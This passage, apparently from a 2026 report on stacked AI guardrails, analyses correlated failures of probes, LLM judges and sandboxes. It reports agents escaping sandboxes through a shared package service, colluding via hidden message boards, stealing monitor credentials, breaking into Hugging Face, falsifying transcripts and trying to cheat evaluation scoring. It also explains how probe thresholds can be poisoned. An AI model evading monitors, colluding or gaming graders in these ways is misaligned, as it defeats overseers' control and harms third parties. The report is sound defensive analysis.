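|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
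| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three together is risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the problem of new situations.

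Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning about each cell rather than by measurement, and they call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. For example, they mark RLAIF as prone to narrow training because it resembles RLHF, and note that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models in the original experiments had gone through RLAIF. In places the table is inconsistent with the text of the 2025 preprint. They write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. Counting both would raise its number of failure modes from two to four.

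Even a correct table would not show how correlated the techniques' failures are. A "yes" means a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, and two techniques can fail under the same condition on different cases. RLHF and debate might both break down for very capable models, but at different levels of capability. The number of shared failures also depends on how finely someone divides failures into categories.

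The argument is most useful as a source of testable predictions. Researchers could train several judges from one base model, each with a different technique, and count the attacks that both judges in each pair miss. If Dung and Mai are right, a judge trained with RLHF and one trained with RLAIF should have more missed attacks in common than either has with a judge modified by representation engineering.

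### Probes share the model's own computation

A probe shares more with the guarded model than any other guardrail does, since its input is the model's internal activations. As the model processes each token, every layer computes a list of numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

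Here x is the list of activations, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe on labelled conversations and leave the guarded model unchanged.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that the probe raises an alarm only if several tokens in a row look harmful.

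#### Why probes are cheap

The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so running a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 activations in each, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

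Anthropic uses a probe to decide when to run a guardrail that needs more computing power. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe read every conversation and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The final decision combined both scores. This arrangement used 3.5% as much computing power as the company's previous guardrails and about a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on all the traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

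Kramár and colleagues report similar savings, with probes that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. When they sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes for cyberattack requests into Gemini.

#### What a probe can detect that an outside classifier can't

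Suppose an attacker encodes a request and the agent decodes it to answer. An outside classifier has to decode the text for itself, and may be too small to do so. The agent's activations should contain some trace of the decoded meaning, which a probe can read. Kramár and colleagues cite an experiment by Youstra and colleagues in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against attacks written in cipher. A probe also avoids the mismatches described earlier, because it works on the same tokens as the guarded model, including any special tokens.

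Results from Anthropic suggest that this access adds something. Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two outside classifiers scored about 7,000 conversations from attempts to break the safeguards. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the better classifier than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This was so even though the probe was trained on the same kind of data, with labels from a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from the guarded model itself. In this comparison, the guardrail that shared the most with the guarded model also added the most to the better classifier.

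A probe still depends on the model it guards. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes a dangerous request from a harmless one, the probe has nothing to detect. A model could also learn to evade the probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite work in which fine-tuning taught a model to alter the activations a probe was reading, which lowered the probe's detection rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* leaves open how well its probes would work on a model that tries to evade them, and warns of a particular risk if developers use probe scores as a training signal.

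Probes also have their own weaknesses. One of Kramár and colleagues' simple probes, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed among long stretches of code, probably because it averaged its score over the whole text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed only 6% of these long attacks. Newer probe designs that look for the most suspicious passage missed about 3%, even though they were also trained only on short prompts.

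### What happens to a probe when the model changes?

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. If the company updates the model without retraining the probe, the probe receives different activations for the same text. An outside classifier has its own weights, so updating the guarded model doesn't change the classifier's output for a given text.

Shire and Kim measured the effect in 18 tests on 16 updates of publicly available models, using two sets of prompts for two of the updates. They trained each probe on the old version and set its threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they used the same probe and threshold on the new version.

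In ten of the 18 tests, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. In the worst case, an update that turned a Mistral base model into one that follows instructions raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other test, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after an update from one instruction-following Mistral model to the next. The remaining seven tests showed smaller changes.

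A fall in detection is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms. A company will notice false alarms when customers complain, but fewer alarms can look like fewer attacks. A single model update can also weaken two protections at once, if the new version complies with more harmful requests and the probe flags fewer of them.

#### Why a common test misses the problem

Developers often test a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update adds the same amount to every score, even though more prompts then cross the threshold.

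Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 1% of them exceed it. If every score rises by one standard deviation, about 9% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. If every score falls by one standard deviation, only about 0.04% will, and the probe will miss more attacks. The AUROC is the same in all three cases.

The real updates behaved much like this, although they changed the spread of the scores as well as the average. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests, and every probe was still usable under a published set of AUROC rules. When Shire and Kim instead estimated the new false-alarm rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts, they flagged 92% of the damaged cases in the first group of updates, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. These cases include probes on many layers of each model. The estimate also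 flagged about 10% of the undamaged cases.

#### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a threshold that again flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this in nine tests, and it brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target without any new labels. It doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the worst Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold detected 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

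The repair also makes the stored prompts a target. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the new threshold rose so far that the probe detected at most 1.7% of attacks. An insider who can edit the stored prompts could nearly disable the probe without changing it or the model.

Someone who controls the update can also train the model to make the probe less sensitive to one category of harm. Shire and Kim tried this attack on three categories. For one of them, it worked in three out of five attempts, and neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false-alarm rate revealed it. A test on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts from each category detected it, but they added this test after seeing the results, so no attacker had yet tried to get around it.

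## What have tests of stacked guardrails found?

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, lists as a key open question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to give real assurance. Two other 2026 studies ran several layers on the same cases and counted joint failures. Both found layers that fail together far more often than the product rule predicts, but neither could establish why.

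### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang tested guardrails that approve or refuse an agent's actions, as the judge does in the coding-agent service. One layer was a program that searched each proposed action for 174 text patterns. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

All five layers rated the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block and 379 were harmless. The error counts exclude the other 180, which deserved only a warning. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

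| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Haiku judge caught about half of what the Opus judge missed, and the rule layer caught nearly 90% of it. The Opus judge therefore worked better with the rule layer than with the Haiku judge, although the rule layer missed more on its own.

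Pairs of judges counted as 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers, and the rule layer with one judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together counted as only 1.65. Using judges from different vendors made little difference. Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairings with the other judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

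A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. An extra set of cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught only actions that three judges together were already catching.

#### Weaker results on unfamiliar actions

The rule layer had an advantage on most of these actions because its developers had tuned it on one of the three sets and added rules when a second set exposed gaps. It missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in the third set, which covers cloud permissions and similar matters that the default rules don't target.

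Yang also ran the rules and three of the judges on 558 risky scripts from RedCode-Exec, a test set made by another team. The rules missed 77% of the scripts, and the judges missed 60–73%. On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43–0.49, compared with 0.86–1.10 on the main set. They still overlapped less than pairs of judges, which scored 0.11–0.19.

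Even the main result does not prove that the rule layer and a judge fail independently. They missed so few actions together that the data could not rule out a substantial correlation, so Yang claims only to have detected none.

#### Does sending a case to a human count as a catch?

A layer could also answer "review", which refers the action to a person. The GPT-5.5 judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other layers did it for 2 to 17 each. The table above counts referrals as catches, which means the GPT-5.5 judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. With referrals counted as misses, as in the layer counts above, it missed 9.8% and did not stand out from the other judges.

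Changing whether referrals count as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them favoured the GPT-5.5 judge every time. Whether they should count depends on what happens next. A referral can stop an attack if the coding-agent company holds the command until someone has checked it, but not if nobody reads the queue and commands run after a timeout. If every layer refers its doubtful cases to the same few people, those reviewers are also a shared dependency.

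#### A judge that changed without notice

Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, the substitution showed only in a field that recorded which model had replied. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set but 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. Yang had planned to analyse only the answers from the model that handled most batches. That would have discarded half of the dangerous actions, so the main results combine both models' answers.

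Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one mechanism that may have contributed. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as potentially offensive cybersecurity work, the request can be switched from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, including in Claude Code. The classifiers also check files and other content that the model reads. But Anthropic says users see a notice when the model switches, which is inconsistent with the 36 batches that had no notice. Requests made through the API don't switch models unless the customer has set this up.

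Such a switch could remove diversity where a company needs it. Suppose the company uses Opus 5 for one judge and Opus 4.8 for another. If dangerous-looking commands make the first judge fall back to Opus 4.8, the same model gives both verdicts on those commands. Changing versions can also alter accuracy. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one test and 38 in another. Yang recommends recording which model actually answered each call.

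### Seven safeguards against an attacker that adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguard layers against automated attacks that adapt to them. The guarded model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that refuses relatively little, and the attacks were meant to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. The first attack recombined stock sentences around each request and kept the most promising versions. The second used a language model to rewrite the request based on the guarded model's reply. Each attack ran three times against each safeguard and could use information about how that safeguard worked.

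| Safeguard | What it does | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate language model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the guarded model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
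| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the guarded model | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the guarded model | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The second attack usually did worse than the first because it had about a thirtieth of the search budget, but it got past the guard model six times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard model flagged the first attack's stock phrasing as a jailbreak attempt, while the second attack's rewritten requests looked harmless. A company that tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated its best layer.

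The study separates three questions about joint failure:

1. Can an attacker obtain the same harmful behaviours past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
2. Do two layers fail on the same prompt?
3. What gets past the assembled stack?

An attacker might use one prompt to get a forbidden answer past a filter and a different prompt to get the same answer past a classifier, though neither prompt would get past both. The answer to the first question would then be yes, and to the second, no. Neither answer determines the answer to the third, because a layer can change what later layers receive.

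#### The same behaviours

When the first attack targeted each layer separately, pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62 on average. These runs tended to succeed on the same requests because the model complied with some requests more readily than others, so the correlations between layers are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

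Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread among the three estimates of the baseline (0.56 to 0.66). The layers were far from independent, but the experiment found no sign that any particular pairing was the cause. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because it blocked nearly everything, which left little variation to correlate.

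Alotaibi and Ahmed then controlled for the difficulty of each request, measured by how often the unprotected model complied with it. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. With a different statistical model, the share was 83%. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the share was only 34% using the first method.

#### The same prompts

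To answer the second question, they ran 800 of the resulting prompts through every layer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so each had a correlation of exactly 1 with the other and with no safeguard at all. Without a run on the unprotected model, nobody could tell from the correlation between the two layers whether they shared a weakness or did nothing.

A high block rate can also overstate how much protection a guardrail adds. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented few successful attacks, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

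#### The whole stack

Without the guard model, attacks on the six-layer stack succeeded 57% of the time. If the layers failed independently, multiplying their separate rates would give about 14%. When tested separately, all six layers failed on the same 47% of requests, which is also below the stack's actual rate. The best single layer let through 65% of attacks on its own, so adding the other five reduced the rate by only about 7 percentage points. Adding the guard model lowered the rate to 2.3%, but the guard model alone let through 3%, and that difference is too small to show that the other layers helped.

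The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. Of those 83 prompts, 23 had not been refused by any single layer. Two of the layers change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

These results come from small, old models and single prompts rather than from a modern agent. The method also works only when each layer sometimes fails, because a layer that blocks everything has no misses to correlate with those of other layers.

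### Are shared parts to blame, or hard cases?

If two judges miss the same commands because they share a base model, switching one of them to a different base model should help. If the commands are hard for any judge, the company needs a layer that uses different information or a different method.

Yang estimated that case difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses. The figure depends on how one counts referrals and which other layers one uses to measure difficulty. Including the rule layer lowers the share, because the cases its text patterns miss are not especially hard for a judge.

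Both studies can only estimate difficulty indirectly. Yang counts how many other layers miss a case, so a blind spot they all share just makes the case look hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the unprotected model's behaviour, but all their layers surround that model. A weakness of the model that undermines several layers would count as difficulty, so controlling for difficulty could remove the effect they were looking for.

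In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) demonstrate the problem with leaderboard data like those Kim and colleagues used. Allowing each question its own difficulty removed most of the excess agreement between models and made some of it negative. But OpenAI's models also seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, because the analysis attributed their shared errors to hard questions. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

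Models from different families can also make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined the errors of 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The errors correlated strongly, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. Similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all cause this correlation, although removing suspected mistakes in the key changed the average errors only slightly.

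#### An experiment that could separate them

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testing for a shared cause requires changing the shared part while keeping the defences the same. For a base model, researchers could:

1. Choose several base models with different training histories.
2. Build several guardrails from each by the same method, using different samples of the same labelled attacks.
3. Adjust every guardrail to miss the same share of a separate set of attacks, say 10%.
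4. Run them all on the same new cases and compare pairs that share a base model with pairs that don't.

This design avoids having to estimate difficulty, because both kinds of pair face the same cases. Littlewood and Miller's model applies here if base models A and B take the place of their two methods. Pairs built from A then have a joint miss rate of E[θ_A²], pairs built from B have E[θ_B²], and mixed pairs have E[θ_Aθ_B]. Averaging the first two and subtracting the third gives

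½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

This number measures the extra joint failure that comes from sharing a base model, because cases that are equally hard for both kinds of guardrail add nothing to it.

Suppose pairs of guardrails built on the same base model jointly miss 5.3% of cases, and pairs built on different base models jointly miss 4.0%. Independent guardrails would jointly miss 1%, so the excess is 4.3 points for same-base pairs and 3.0 points for mixed pairs. Using different base models would then remove 1.3 points, or about 30% of the excess. The rest could come from hard cases or from something the two base models still share, such as public training text. Researchers could repeat the experiment with another part changed, such as the tokenizer.

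The test would have to be large, because with Yang's 560 dangerous actions, these rates would produce about 30 and 22 joint misses, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Several thousand cases and more than two base models would give a clearer answer.

The same design could test the effect of sharing between a guardrail and the model it guards. Researchers would build both agents and guardrails from A and B, then count the attacks that an agent obeys and a guardrail lets through. If sharing matters, the matched combinations should fail together more often than the mixed ones.

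### Does correlation matter against an intelligent adversary?

Critics of this approach argue that it suits accidents better than attacks. If one weakness lets an attacker past the classifier and an unrelated one lets them past the judge, a single attack can exploit both, even though the two failures might almost never happen together by chance.

As evidence for this view, Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an experiment in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

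But an attacker has to work to make several safeguards fail together, and separating the safeguards can make this harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider an attacker who wants to break into several servers. The attacker has to guess every password if each server has its own strong one, but if the servers share a software defect, breaking into the rest after the first takes almost no extra effort.

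Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate how much harder it is to attack an electric motor with three encrypted control channels when the channels use different keys. An attacker who can forge messages on two channels controls the motor. If all three share one key, an attacker who tries a fraction τ of the possible keys succeeds with probability τ. If the keys differ, the probability of finding two with the same number of tries is about τ²/2. To succeed with probability q, the attacker needs about √(2/q) times as much effort as with a single key, which is about three times as much for a 20% chance of success and ten times as much for a 2% chance.

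The benefit shrinks when each channel is weak. An attacker who wants at least a 50% chance of success then needs only 1.7 to 2 times the effort. This may partly explain why Alotaibi and Ahmed's six weak layers achieved so little together. The numbers don't carry over directly to guardrails, though, because guessing one random key doesn't help an attacker guess the next, whereas a disguise that fools one guardrail may fool another. An attacker also needs a single input that gets past every guardrail, which can be harder than beating them one at a time.

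Overlap between layers' weaknesses can matter more when attackers can choose the type of attack. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of plainly worded attacks and 40% of disguised ones, and fail independently within each type. An attacker who sends only disguised attacks gets past both layers 16% of the time. If one layer instead misses 40% of plain attacks and 1% of disguised ones, the attacker succeeds only 0.4% of the time with either type. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack, because an average over all types would hide this difference.

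Such figures can help a company choose its layers, but they can't replace an attack on the finished stack. The coding-agent company could attack its whole service with at least two unrelated methods and record how many attempts each success took. If it gave the judge a different base model and repeated the attacks with the same resources, the change in attempts per success would show how much protection the separate model added.

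## What happens when sandboxes and monitors depend on shared services?

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when every guardrail misjudges its commands. But an agent needs outside software and data to do useful work, so most sandboxes have openings to other services. If many sandboxes use the same service, an agent that takes over that service may get around all of them. This happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

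### What a sandbox isolates and what it still shares

Containers and virtual machines are two common kinds of sandbox. A container keeps an agent's programs and files apart from others on the same machine but uses that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the virtual machine.

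| Boundary | What the sandbox does | What it usually still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and files | Hides other programs and their files from the agent | The stored image from which each sandbox starts |
| Kernel | Gives the agent a separate kernel, if the sandbox is a virtual machine | The host's kernel, if it is a container |
| Network | Blocks connections except to approved services | Those approved services, such as a package mirror |
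| Credentials | Holds only the keys the agent needs | The services that issue and store keys, and sometimes the keys themselves |

Sandboxes also send records of the agent's actions to a shared log store, and some of the software that produces those records may run inside the sandbox.

In the coding-agent service, the sandbox can't connect to the company's other machines. But repairing a test often means installing a library, so the company would probably make an exception for its package mirror. The mirror needs internet access to fetch new packages. The sandbox's firewall would then block the agent's own internet connections but not those the mirror makes on the agent's behalf.

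### One package service for many sandboxes

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a similar arrangement. Each training or evaluation run had its own containers, many of them without internet access. To install software, agents contacted Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally. This kept the containers away from public package libraries, a sensible precaution given attacks like the one on LiteLLM. But OpenAI had given many of the sandboxes the same Artifactory credential.

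#### A message channel and a route to the internet

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach without the internet. It attacked Artifactory to try to get them. The attack failed, but the agent wrote a file to Artifactory in the process. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential let agents write to Artifactory as well as read from it, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw to leave notes.

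A shared credential also makes it hard to tell which sandbox did what. Staff can't revoke it for one agent without cutting off all the others.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to fetch material from the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 11 June, the company began training a new model meant to be highly persistent. It had access to Artifactory and could benefit from the messages earlier models had left, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory, and soon ran their own commands on it. Their activity overloaded the service, which stopped working late on 4 July.

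#### The rebuilt service

While investigating the outage on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of Artifactory with the known flaw, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

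Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, agents again reached a public website, and by 16:01 they had a new message board.

The rebuild failed partly because OpenAI kept the same product between the sandboxes and the internet. As in ORNL's account of redundant software, a fresh copy of a program has the same undiscovered faults as the old one. Artifactory also isn't designed to keep its users from communicating, and removing the shared credential didn't prevent the new message board. Agents wrote these messages as folder names, which required only the minimal permissions for installing packages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

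The rebuild also left the model unchanged. The agents that set up the new board ran on the persistent research model, which OpenAI had trained while the old board and internet route were open. During one of the training runs behind this model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their assigned tasks, and training rewarded some of this behaviour. Weaknesses in the training sandboxes therefore probably helped produce a model whose agents looked for weaknesses in the evaluation sandboxes.

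On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, even though the network controls had worked as configured.

Preventing both problems would have required two changes. Giving each sandbox its own copy of Artifactory would have stopped agents from exchanging messages through it, but they could still have reached the internet through their own copies. If the sandboxes had instead shared one copy with no internet access, agents could still have used it to exchange messages. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes.

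#### Substituted software images

Artifactory also supplied container images, the packaged files from which containers start. From 9 July, agents tried to replace one, and they got Artifactory to store an image they controlled under a trusted image's name. Containers set to use the trusted image could later have started from the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

The agents were trying to control the program their evaluation assigned them to attack. The same kind of substitution could do more damage in the coding-agent service. If the company's guardrails started from images in the same mirror, an agent could replace a guardrail's software without touching the server running it, and the new software would take over at the next restart.

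#### Why one discovery affected so many sandboxes

The July evaluations used ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

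When sandboxes share a service, a single flaw can let many more agents out. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the sandboxes share nothing, one agent gets out on average. If the way out is in a shared service and the first agent to find it can tell the others, all 1,000 may follow. The chance that at least one agent finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so if the others always follow, the average number that get out rises from 1 to about 630.

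The agents also had a common reason to look for a way out. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board. In ORNL's terms, the impossible tasks were a trigger that reached many sandboxes at once. Agents that couldn't succeed in the intended way looked for another, and Artifactory was one of the few things outside the sandbox that they could reach.

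On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents were trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so they could cheat. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called this the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models.

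### A monitor's credentials among the stolen secrets

On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of Artifactory. They used it to regain administrator access and then moved into OpenAI's cloud systems. At 14:43 UTC, they read 956 secrets from a service that stored passwords and keys. These included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59, they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of an Artifactory container and take control of the machine running it.

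The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access to other systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 and discovered the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the tool's credentials, so it isn't evidence that the tool could keep working after an attacker had stolen them. OpenAI's report mentions no attempt to use the sensor credentials, so the incident doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had tried. Depending on what the credentials permitted, an attacker might have sent false readings or switched sensors off.

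The tool also appears to have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The report lists no alert from OpenAI's own systems between 7 July, when the evaluations restarted, and 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI at first contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. The tool may have missed the attack because the agents' traffic passed through Artifactory, which OpenAI expected to contact the internet.

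The coding-agent company could protect its monitor by keeping the monitor's credentials somewhere that the sandbox manager's credentials can't open.

### Failed layers, missing layers and a human decision

Not everything that went wrong was a common-mode failure.

| Protection | What happened | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between sandboxes | Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory | Common-mode failure |
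| Block on internet access | Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | Common-mode failure |
| Trusted container images | Artifactory stored a substitute, which no container is known to have run | Common-mode weakness |
| Production classifiers | OpenAI had switched them off for the evaluation | Missing layer |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | OpenAI wasn't running it on these evaluations | Missing layer |
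| Security monitoring tool | It raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the evaluation continue | Human decision |

The first three problems came from Artifactory. A company can fix such problems by removing the shared service or limiting what it can do. Adding more sandboxes that use it wouldn't help.

A missing layer lets everything through, so its miss rate is 100%. In the product rule, this multiplies the joint miss rate by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The fix is to switch the layer on or find a substitute.

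OpenAI left the production classifiers off to measure everything the models could do. According to the company, these classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so the classifiers would probably have stopped legitimate attempts along with the break-in. An evaluation of dangerous skills therefore needs a stronger sandbox and stronger monitors than an ordinary product does.

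Monitoring the models' reasoning would have interfered less. Such a monitor reads the text a model writes while working through a task, and many of the agents wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI had used this method mainly for its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate was made after researchers had studied the behaviour they wanted the monitor to detect, so it may overstate what the monitor would have caught in July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), citing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools.

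The monitoring tool was working on 27 June and detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, and Artifactory's outage came a week later.

Some of what the responders learned then seems to have been lost. OpenAI says that during the July rebuild, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance. The repairs focused on Artifactory's flaws and credentials, and agents soon had another board. In the coding-agent service, every alert likewise depends on staff who can recognize its importance and have the authority to stop the agent.

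### False entries in the records

Agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, the records of their reasoning, commands and results. They expected a model to read each transcript and reject any answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such model.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July. At least 96, or about 7%, contained falsified commands or results. Agents had found ways to interfere with the software that ran their commands, and eventually a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" and no pause.

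All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The commands an agent used to set up the technique also still appeared in its transcript. The investigators warn that more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

This kind of falsification could defeat two of the coding-agent company's layers at once. The judge approves the command it receives, and the log store records that same command, but the sandbox runs a different one. The judge and the log store both depend on the software that carries out commands, even if they run on separate servers and share no model.

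#### Were earlier entries changed?

Many agents also aimed to remove evidence that was already in their transcripts. Some edited log files in their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate system had recorded those. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent had succeeded in changing an earlier entry, though they could not rule it out.

Containers also sometimes reset and erased recent activity, and the investigators estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board.

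The copy of the message board had a different weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran Artifactory. The agents under investigation had therefore controlled the service that held the evidence. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, partly because the deletion attempts they saw had failed.

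#### Do the two accounts conflict?

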